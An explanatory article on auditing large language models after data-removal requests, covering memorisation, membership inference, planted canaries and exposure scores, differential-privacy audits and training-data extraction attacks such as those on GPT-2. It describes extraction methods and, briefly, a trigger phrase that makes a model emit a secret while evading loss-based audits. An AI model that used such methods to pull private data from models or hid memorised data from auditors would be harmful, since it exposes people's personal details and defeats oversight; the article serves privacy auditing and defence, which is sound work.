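# Memorisation tests and data-removal audits for large language models

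## What an audit after a data removal has to decide

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by fitting billions of internal numbers to a large body of text. They memorise some of that text, which becomes a problem when somebody asks the developer to remove part of it. A removal audit is a set of tests that an evaluator runs on a model after such a removal to judge whether the removed data can still be detected in it.

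Suppose a retailer fine-tunes an existing language model (trains it a little further) on 1,000 customer-service conversations. A customer whose name, address and phone number appear in one of them asks the retailer to erase it. Staff delete the file the same week, but the fine-tuned model stays unchanged on the server and keeps answering other customers. Anthropic discloses a similar gap in *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for Claude users, which explains that a deleted chat will not go into future training but that its data remains in models whose training is under way or finished.

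Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, grants a right to erasure in specified circumstances. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that Article 17 prescribes no test for a trained model.

### Probability, loss and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of an existing passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives each of its tokens, based on the tokens before it. If the four tokens of a passage get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the passage gets 0.01.

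For long passages these products become absurdly small, so researchers mostly work with the loss, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

where T is the number of tokens and each probability is conditional on the tokens before it. The four-token passage has a loss of about 1.15, using natural logarithms. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and a very surprising one adds a lot.

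Training computes the loss on example texts and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that loss. Anthropic writes on a page about privacy requests that models "do not store text like a database". After training, a model makes its predictions from the weights alone and does not go back to the training files. Deleting a file therefore does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

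Removing data from a search engine is much easier than removing it from a language model. As Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, a search engine refers to outside documents through an index, so its operator can delete the relevant entry, whereas a language model spreads information across its parameters with no link back to the source. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), an adversary who can only query the model can often recover information left after a removal.

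### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence unusually high probability because the sequence was in its training data. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorised sequence. Membership inference is deciding from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Extraction requires memorisation by definition, but otherwise the three coincide less often than one might expect.

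Judging whether a probability is unusually high requires a baseline, because a good model gives fairly high probability to any fluent text. The baseline comes from control records, which are records of the same kind that were certainly not in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. Their control was a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. After the researchers removed quotations of older text from the control, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than anything left in it. Yet an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word. The least probable memorised passages have a probability of around 10⁻²¹, so producing one of them with 95% confidence would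 take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong membership test on a small model that the researchers had trained on about seven million texts. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. The researchers could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability; the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

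The opposite can also happen. Suppose the retailer's customer has a conversation of 200 tokens, ten of them the digits of her phone number, and the model has memorised only the number. Given the words before it, the model completes all ten digits, which blind guessing would do once in ten billion tries, so the number has been extracted. But a membership test that uses the average loss over the whole conversation detects very little. If the other 190 tokens have an average loss of 3, memorising the digits lowers the overall average only from about 2.97 to 2.85, and ordinary conversations differ from one another by more than that.

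Finally, a model can produce a text exactly even if that text was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model completed perfectly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them. As far as the researchers could trace, the causes were near-duplicates that had survived the deletion or patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues call this "completion" and use "extraction" only for text that was demonstrably in the training set.

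### The model that never had the records

That last experiment rules out the most obvious standard for an audit, that the updated model must never produce the removed text. A model that never trained on the text will sometimes fail that test. If the customer's conversation includes the retailer's standard refund letter, a model trained only on the other 999 conversations will very likely reproduce the letter too.

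An audit has to decide whether the updated model behaves like a reference model. The records to be removed are called the forget set, and the training records that stay are called the retain set. The usual reference for a successful removal comes from exact retraining, which means training again by the same procedure without the forget set. If the updated model outputs nothing about a customer whose records were removed, that is not enough to show that the removal succeeded, and it is not always necessary.

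"Behaves like" has a strict meaning and several looser ones. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two correct retraining runs give slightly different models. In the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), exact unlearning requires the updated models and the retrained ones to have the same probability distribution over that randomness. An audit usually has only a finite list of prompts, and agreement on those is not enough to show that the distributions are the same.

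The reference is also limited, because it shows only what the model would be like without the forget set in this round of training. If the customer once posted her complaint on a public forum, and the original developer trained the base model on that forum, the retrained model will also carry a trace of it. Gulati and Wunder therefore treat retraining as an empirical reference for fine-tuning, not as a certificate.

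Retraining after every removal request may be the right answer for a small fine-tuned model, and the retailer can then serve the retrained model directly. For a large model trained from scratch, it is impractical as a routine. Hayes and colleagues describe training even one such model as often prohibitively expensive for researchers, and the number of requests could be large. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results, by Staufer's figures. Finding what to delete also takes work, since text about one person may sit in many documents. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes two ways to reduce the amount of retraining. A developer can collect requests and honour them all at the next scheduled retraining, which leaves people waiting. Or it can split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and retrain only the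 one affected, though large models gain so much from pooling data that few developers would want to split it very far.

The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which uses little compute to change a trained model so that it behaves as if the forget set had not been used. A typical method briefly continues training to raise the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Such methods generally come without proof that they work, so they need an audit. They can also damage the model, and a badly damaged model may look as if unlearning had worked when it has just become bad at everything. An audit therefore has to measure performance on the retain set too. Even where retraining takes too much compute to be the remedy, a handful of retraining runs can show whether the audit's tests give the right answer on a model that really did train without the records.

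### Who tests, and with what access

The customer, like any other user, can only type prompts and read the replies. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access and contrast it with white-box access to the model's inner workings. With black-box access, she can test whether the model outputs her address when she asks for it in various ways. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks such checks as the weakest form of assurance, since traces can persist inside a model without appearing in its answers.

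Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. An evaluator can use these to compute the loss on any record, and to calculate a passage's probability directly, even when it is as low as 10⁻²¹, instead of sampling until the passage appears. Someone who can only sample replies would miss most of what Cooper and colleagues found in *The Da Vinci Code*.

An auditor working for the provider or a regulator may get two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after the removal, and can compare the loss on each record between them. This mainly addresses the separate question of which records the provider set out to remove, and it can work even when the released model no longer shows any sign of having been trained on them. An auditor with full access to the weights can also inspect the model's internal activations, or its gradients, which measure how the loss would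 respond to small changes in each weight.

Third parties can often use only the black-box interface, and their access depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Companies cite trade secrets and privacy. The privacy concern has some basis, since Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have extracted training data through ordinary interfaces. Their study found that deeper access was decisive for detecting manipulated audit evidence, but that more queries and computing power helped more with measuring a classifier's fairness. It did not cover data removal, so which would help more there is an open question.

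### Reading the scores

Most membership tests give each record a score, and a higher score means the record looks more like training data. The score can simply be the negative of the model's loss on the record. The auditor then has to summarise how well the scores separate members (here, the removed records) from non-members (the controls).

The most common summary is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. An AUC far below 0.5 is not reassuring, because the test still separates the two groups but ranks them in reverse. The other summary is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of members the test finds when it may wrongly flag only a set share of non-members. The scores below are invented.

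| Test | Five removed records | Five control records | AUC | Removed records found with no control flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99, 60, 40, 35, 20 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 0.52 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 65, 60, 55, 45, 40 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 0.52 | 0 of 5 |

Five removed records and five controls make 25 pairs. In both tests, the removed record scores higher in 13 of them, or 0.52, which is very close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But in test A, one removed record scores 99, higher than every control, so the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of zero is 20%, compared with 0% in test B. If that record is the customer's, the near-chance average should not reassure her.

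An attack can identify some members reliably and still have an AUC near chance. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe an imaginary attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. They put its AUC at about 51%, but counting pairs gives 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, which is even closer to chance. Realistic audits can have the same problem. Gulati and Wunder run four checks on each model updated by approximate unlearning, and the membership check accepts an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. If 19 of 200 removed records scored above every control and the other 181 were at chance, the AUC would be 0.5475 and the model would pass that check.

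A good average can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a leak when the test's most confident answers are unreliable. Carlini and colleagues ran a simple loss-based test on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images it most confidently marked as members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

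They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1%, because removed records are usually rare. Suppose there is one removed record for every 100 others, and a test finds 20% of the removed records while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It then raises five false flags for every correct one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the same share found, it raises one false flag for every two correct ones. Measuring a rate that low takes at least a thousand controls. With five, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 20%.

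## Planted secrets: the canary test and the exposure score

Real records that resemble the removed ones and were certainly absent from training are hard to find, especially in large numbers. An evaluator who controls the training data can instead write a batch of artificial records, add a randomly chosen half to the training data and keep the other half out. The planted records are called canaries. Because the split is random, the held-out records are valid controls. Ready-made benchmarks don't guarantee this. Gulati and Wunder found one whose "non-members" were such poor controls that even an exactly retrained model failed the test.

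### A sentence with a blank

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for language models in *The Secret Sharer*. They start from a fixed format with a blank, such as "The random number is ___", fill the blank with random digits and insert the resulting sentence, the canary, into the training data once or many times. After training, they compute the probability that the model gives to every possible way of filling the blank and sort these from most to least probable. The canary's rank is its position in this list. A model may give some digits higher probability than others, but because the canary's digits were drawn at random, it cannot systematically favour them unless it was trained on them.

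In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on 5 MB of financial news plus a sentence containing a nine-digit number. Of the billion possible numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it in a single digit. A program that always picks the most probable next digit would still have missed the planted number, because it began with 2 and the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0.

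Exposure turns the rank into a score in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

For a six-digit secret there are a million possibilities, and log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9.

| Rank among 1,000,000 | Exposure in bits | Chance of a rank this good without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | certain |

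The score measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret. Without the model, finding a six-digit secret takes about 500,000 guesses on average. With the model, the guesser works down the sorted list, so the number of guesses equals the secret's rank. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses. A score of 1 means that the model gives no help, and it is the median score for canaries that were not in the training data. The highest possible score rises with the length of the secret, from 13.3 bits for four digits to 29.9 for nine, so two canaries that both rank first can have very different scores.

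The largest test in the paper was on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users, so it could have shown one person's words to another. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries of five or seven random words, with the first two and last two words treated as known and the middle as secret. They inserted each canary between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model. The canaries inserted least often had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised it only to about 10 bits. Carlini and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model was a thousand times more likely to produce the canary than another random phrase. Strictly, 10 bits means only that the canary ranked in the top thousandth of possible phrases. With three secret words and a vocabulary of at least 10,000 words, roughly a billion or more other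 phrases would still rank above it.

Smaller models memorised much faster. A translation model memorised its canary completely after four insertions. In the news model, exposure peaked just as the loss on unseen text reached its lowest point, so stopping training before the model overfits does not prevent memorisation. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not help either.

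### When there are too many secrets to rank

A three-word blank has too many possible fillings to rank them all. The simplest alternative is to draw fillings at random, count the share to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the canary, and take the negative log₂ of that share. If 5 of 1,000 fillings are at least as probable as the canary, its exposure is about 7.6 bits. A sample of 1,000 cannot measure exposure much above 10 bits, because a strongly memorised canary will be more probable than every filling in the sample.

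For those cases, Carlini and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a skewed bell curve to the losses of the sampled fillings and calculating how much of the curve lies below the canary's loss. For the nine-digit format, they compared the curve with the losses of all one billion fillings, and it fitted almost perfectly. The estimate has no upper limit, so it can exceed the true maximum for the format. It also depends on the far tail of the curve, where few or no samples are available to check it, so the fit may be worse for an unusual format.

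The researchers tried to extract the canaries to test whether high exposure predicts successful extraction. Their search builds up a secret digit by digit and always extends the most probable partial secret found so far. It recovered a nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries, whereas trying every number would take a billion. For a blank with about 30 bits of possibilities, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Exposure near the maximum is therefore a good indication that an attacker can extract the secret, at least if the attacker knows the format and can see the model's probabilities.

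### What a threshold means

Suppose a model fails an audit if any canary has an exposure of k bits or more. If a canary was never in the training data, every rank from 1 to N is equally likely. An exposure of at least k bits requires a rank of at most N/2ᵏ, so the chance that this canary causes a false alarm is about 2⁻ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,024 for 10 bits.

With 100 such canaries, the chance that at least one reaches 10 bits is

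1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9%

So the rule would reject about one in eleven models that had never seen any of the canaries. Lowering that rate to 1% requires a threshold of 13.3 bits, which a canary with a four-digit blank can reach only by ranking first. An auditor who wants to use many canaries and still get few false alarms needs blanks with more possible values.

This calculation works for any model, however it was trained, and requires no retraining. Few other memorisation tests have a false-alarm rate that can be worked out in advance.

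Even when every canary scores below the threshold, the scores as a group can show memorisation that a test of the highest score alone would miss. Of 100 canaries that the model never saw, about 12 or 13 should exceed 3 bits. If 40 of 100 planted canaries do, the model has clearly retained something about the group, even if none scores close to 10 bits.

### Differential privacy

Canaries also serve to check a mathematical promise about training. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

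Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance, often one in 100,000 or less. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. At ε = 1 an outcome can be up to 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, and at ε = 5 up to 148 times. If D′ is the dataset without the customer's conversation, the definition compares the original model with an exactly retrained one, so when ε is very small, little of the conversation's influence is left to remove.

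The usual way to get such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size and adding random noise to every update. Carlini and colleagues tried it on their small news model. Without it, the canary had an exposure of 31 bits and they could extract it. In six models trained with noise, at values of ε from 0.65 to a billion, the estimated exposure was between 1.1 and 3.2 bits. An unseen canary scores 3.2 or more about 11% of the time, so none of these results is clear evidence of memorisation. An ε of a billion gives no meaningful guarantee, but the model trained at that setting could still do well on this test because ε is only an upper limit on leakage, and the actual leakage can be far lower.

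An audit approaches ε from below. Let S be the set of models on which a membership test flags a given canary. The probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the canary was in the training data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Putting these into the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

When δ is tiny, this lower bound on ε is about ln(TPR/FPR). If a developer claims ε = 1 and an audit shows that ε must be at least 2, the proof or the code has a mistake. If the audit gives a lower bound of only 0.5, the result is consistent with the claim but does not prove it.

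Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of canary matters here. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without differential privacy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a simple loss test found 4.2% of canaries with random secrets but 49.6% of better-designed canaries. By the formula, these rates give lower bounds of about 1.4 and 3.9. An auditor using the random canaries would have greatly underestimated how much this training leaked.

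Those bounds ignore sampling error. With 500 planted canaries and 500 held out, a false-positive rate of 1% is only five false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1%. Allowing for chance in both rates at 95% confidence lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 3.1. Even a test that made no mistakes on these 1,000 canaries could not show an ε much above 5, because zero false alarms in 500 is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%.

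### Auditing in a single training run

Strictly, the two rates in the formula are probabilities over repeated training, so the auditor should train hundreds of models, many with the canary and many without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data, then trains the model once. She scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about those in the middle. She then calculates the lower bound from the number of correct guesses.

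In the simplest case, δ is zero. Before anyone looks at the model, the odds that a canary is in the training data are even. Under differential privacy, the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 50% at ε = 0, 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. If the auditor gets 90 out of 100 guesses right, she can rule out ε = 1 with great confidence.

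Panda and colleagues used this method with 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses. Even 100 correct guesses would show only that ε is at least 2.99 at 99% confidence, so an audit of this size could never confirm that a model leaks as much as ε = 4 allows. When they trained the small model GPT-2 with a guarantee of ε = 4, their best canary design gave lower bounds averaging 0.97 at 95% confidence, against 0.09 for random canaries. Each canary appeared about 100 times during that training. When they trained for so few steps that each appeared about once, the audit detected no leakage.

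The gap between 1 and 4 may mean that the guarantee is pessimistic or that the audit is weak, and an auditor cannot tell which from the result alone. There is good reason to suspect the audit. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method of Steinke and colleagues does not recover the true ε even for the simplest case of adding Gaussian noise. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, the main obstacle is interference, in which the effects of one canary obscure those of others in the same model. Researchers are still improving the method. For example, *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets more information from a single run by proving that the canary score is approximately Gaussian, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that are easy to detect and interfere little with each other.

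### Which canaries to plant

In the design that reached 49.6%, Panda and colleagues appended a single secret token to ordinary text. They had added the token to the model's vocabulary for this purpose, so it appeared nowhere else in the training data. A model stores a separate row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes a row noticeably only when its token occurs. A single canary therefore leaves a change in its token's row that no other text overwrites.

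The new-token design came from an attempt to explain a contradiction. Developers who planted random canaries kept reporting that their models memorised little, while outside researchers kept extracting training data from such models. The researchers were recovering whatever was easiest to extract, but the developers were testing strings that might be hard to memorise. New-token canaries don't always do better than random ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, random canaries reached 44.2%, against 28.2% for new tokens. Results also fell sharply when training covered the whole text and not only the secret. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, new-token canaries dropped to 13.2% and random ones to 0.8%.

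Real customer conversations don't contain tokens invented for an audit, so a more natural canary would be useful. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write such canaries. They prompted Google's Gemma 3 12B for emails and raised its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. The results were strange but mostly still read like text. For each type of canary, they made 6,000 examples, planted 3,000 among real emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and held out the other 3,000. They then fine-tuned the same model on the mixture.

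They compared these canaries with random tokens, rare token pairs, filled-in templates of personal details and real Enron emails that they had set aside. The high-temperature texts were the easiest to detect by membership inference. Moderate-temperature texts were the easiest to reconstruct when the model was given 50 tokens and had to produce the next ten, probably because a model can only reproduce text that it is reasonably likely to generate. An auditor worried about both risks should plant both kinds.

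Planted canaries can show up in data that a model generates. Mitchell and colleagues had each fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails, trained a second model on those emails and tested it for the original canaries. The signal was weaker than in the first model but still substantial. If a retailer has already used its model to write synthetic conversations, updating the model will not remove any traces of its training data from those conversations.

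### What comes before the secret, and when

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, October 2026) showed that two canaries with equally random secrets, repeated equally often, can give opposite results. The researchers fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and replies, training them to predict only the replies. Every canary reply contained a four-digit code. In some runs the code was also visible in the input, in others it was encoded there, and in others it was blacked out. For the test, they hid the code in every input.

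The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to sort banking queries. When the code was visible, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, close to the score of an unseen canary. When the code was blacked out, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. The models trained with the code visible had learned to copy it, and when the researchers put a different code in the input, these models reproduced the new one every time. Encoded versions of the code mostly gave results in between.

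If a customer types her phone number and the retailer's agent repeats it in the reply, a model trained on the replies can learn to copy the number from the customer's message. If the agent looks up the number elsewhere and it appears only in the reply, the model can lower its loss only by memorising it. A canary that appears in both the message and the reply could therefore make the model look safe even though it leaks numbers that appeared only in replies.

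Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied when canaries appeared in training and how often other canaries appeared. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, while those in the last fifth reached the maximum. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs, early canaries had the higher median, at 8.8 bits compared with 1.3 for late ones. The median for canaries that appeared four times was 3.4 bits when all canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. Adding more canaries to an audit can therefore change the exposure it measures.

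### Repetition, and an ε of 5

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang asked how often a private detail must appear before someone can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times, in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters. They held out 1,000 similar records as controls and ran the experiment with three random seeds. An extraction counted as successful if the model produced the detail when given the text before it.

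With ordinary training, extraction rose steeply with repetition, but the number of repetitions needed varied widely between models. At ten appearances, the extraction rate was 88% for Gemma-2-2B and 64% for Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma-3-1B, it was near zero at ten appearances and 62% at 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. The extraction rate rose from zero at one appearance to 36% at five and 98% at 50. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in some models, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised the rate at 50 appearances from 62% to 83%.

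With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for details repeated 50 times, and sampling ten answers per detail did not change that. However, only 240 attempts per model involved details repeated 50 times, so a true rate of about 1% could have gone unnoticed. The noise also damaged the models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 79% to 47%. VaultGemma-1B fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. The models may have memorised few phone numbers because they learned little in training overall.

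The mathematical guarantee does not explain the result at 50 repeats either. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that if δ is zero, the chance of extracting a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. For ten random digits and one guess, ε = 5 gives a limit of 148 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 70 million. But the guarantee covers a single record, and k copies multiply ε by k. With four copies the limit is already about 5%, and with five it exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the result. A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further. The guarantee therefore neither predicts nor rules out what Noor and colleagues observed at 50 repeats with their particular attacks and models.

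The same theorem shows why canaries need long random secrets. If an auditor plants two-digit codes, even recovering every one would not disprove the developer's claim of ε = 5, because codes that short are too easy to guess.

### Detecting a record and extracting it

Noor and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores could predict which planted details they would extract. They measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Across all ordinary and clipped training runs, the AUC was 0.69 for the loss, 0.69 for exposure and 0.54 for a recent membership test called Window-Based Comparison. The membership test was nearly useless for predicting whether they would extract a record's phone number, although in other runs it had separated planted from unplanted records with an AUC above 0.96.

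The figure for exposure needs a qualification because Noor and colleagues compared each canary with reference canaries that had different texts and secrets, while Carlini and colleagues compared it with other fillings of the same blank. The newer method turns the loss into a rank without correcting for how predictable each text was to begin with, which explains why the two scores did almost equally well. The result shows that an auditor should attempt extraction directly rather than infer it from a score, but it does not contradict the earlier finding that exposure near its maximum goes with successful extraction.

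Che and colleagues prove that loss-based tests can detect a secret that is impractical to extract and miss one that is easy to extract. For example, a model might split its probability evenly between the right token and one decoy at each step of a 40-token secret. The secret then has a far lower loss than it would have without training, so a membership test flags it, but an attacker faces about a trillion equally likely candidates. In the opposite case, a model behaves normally on the document that contains the secret but outputs the secret after an unrelated trigger phrase, so no test based on the document's loss detects it. Someone who controls the training would have to build such a trigger deliberately, so this is mainly a concern when the auditor does not trust the developer.

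### Do canaries stand for real records?

The main objection to canary tests is that they show only whether the canaries leak. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, add that planting canaries alters the training data, covers only the planted records and ties the audit to one kind of attack. They propose scoring every real record during training by how much its gradient differs from those of the other records in the batch. This score strongly predicted which sequences they could extract, and it needs no planted data. However, it must be computed during training, so it can't be used to audit a model that was trained without it.

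Carlini and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested real secrets. They trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They examined ten of these numbers, which had exposures between 10 and 52 bits, and extracted three, showing that real secrets do leak in the way that canaries do. However, these were small models, each trained repeatedly on a few megabytes of one person's email, which is close to the worst case.

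More recent work suggests that the objection is partly right. High exposure on a canary proves that the training run memorised arbitrary details. Low exposure is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how the canaries compare with the real records. In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, real emails planted as canaries leaked less in the reconstruction test than synthetic canaries generated at moderate temperature. If those synthetic canaries do not leak, then a typical email that appears equally often probably does not either. That inference fails for a phone number that appears 20 times when the canaries appeared once, and for a code found only in the reply when the canaries' codes also appeared in the input. Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

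I would rely most on canaries that match the real records in how often they appear, where the secret is in the text, and when the model sees them in training, because these factors have proved to matter.

### Planting canaries for a removal

To test a removal, the developer must include some canaries among the records it removes. Suppose the retailer invents 300 conversations, each with a random ten-digit order number. It plants 200 in the fine-tuning data and keeps 100 out. When the customer's request arrives, it adds 100 of the planted conversations to the forget set and leaves the other 100 in the retain set.

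After the update, the 100 removed canaries should score like the 100 the model never saw, with a median exposure of about 1 bit and 12 or 13 scores above 3. The retained canaries should still score high. If they have dropped to chance too, the update has probably damaged the model, or the test has stopped working. The retailer also needs scores from before the update, because if the canaries never rose above chance, their low scores afterwards are not evidence that the removal worked.

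That last condition is a problem because a canary that appears once often leaves no measurable trace. The retailer can repeat its canaries until they leave one, but they then represent details that occur many times, unlike the customer's conversation, which occurred once. A release gate that sets a limit on exposure has the same weakness.

Canaries also have to be in place before training starts. If the retailer planted none and the request arrives a year later, it cannot add them to the model it is already serving. It can still test the removal method by fine-tuning a new copy with canaries, using the same procedure, and trying the method on that copy. But this won't show whether the customer's own record still shows in the served model, so the retailer has to test that model for the real record.

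## Recovering training text: from GPT-2 to calibrated extraction tests

The most direct way to test whether a served model has memorised a real record is to try to extract it. An evaluator gives the model the beginning of a customer's conversation and checks whether it produces the rest. The test doesn't require planting text before training, and a customer or judge can easily understand a successful extraction. Researchers have extracted training text from large language models since 2020, and much of their recent work examines what a success or failure proves.

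### Six hundred passages from GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 had memorised some of its training text, even though its average training loss was only about 10% below its average loss on unseen text. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 GB of web pages. Many researchers at the time assumed that large models leaked very little of their training data, because they associated memorisation with overfitting and models trained on huge datasets barely overfit.

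Researchers generated 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each with the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). A third of the texts started from an empty prompt, a third had extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third started from a few tokens of web text. Sorting the texts by probability turned up mostly material that exists in thousands of copies, such as software licences, along with false alarms that repeated one phrase over and over. The researchers therefore looked for texts that were more probable under the large model than a second measure would suggest, such as probability under a smaller GPT-2 or the size of the text after ordinary file compression. This moves repeated phrases down the list, because they score well on both measures, but keeps memorised strings of random characters near the top, because they score well only under the large model.

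*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* selected 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2's output, using 18 combinations of three generation methods and six rankings, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. The model had memorised 604 of them, and in the best combination the share was 67%. Of the memorised passages, 46 contained the names of people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the memorised text occurred in only one training document.

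This attack collects the text a model produces most easily, so it can't be used to test for a particular record. It also gives only a lower bound on how much the model has memorised. The 604 passages make up about 0.00000015% of the training data, which is too low to be a useful estimate.

### The prefix-and-suffix test

An evaluator who has the training data can test it passage by passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The evaluator takes a 100-token passage from the training data and gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The passage counts as extracted if the model continues with the other 50, the suffix, word for word. In most versions of the test, the model uses greedy decoding, always outputting the most probable next token. Fifty tokens are about 25 to 37 words, depending on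 the kind of text.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this kind of test to find out what makes extraction succeed. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on The Pile, a public text collection. They tested whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of about 500,000 sequences, chosen so that long and often-repeated ones were well represented.

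Every tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of sequences extracted. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies and often reproduced those with hundreds. For the largest model, the share of sequences completed rose from 33% to 65% when the prompt grew from 50 to 450 tokens.

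Larger models are also better at predicting text in general, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web pages. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Those it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

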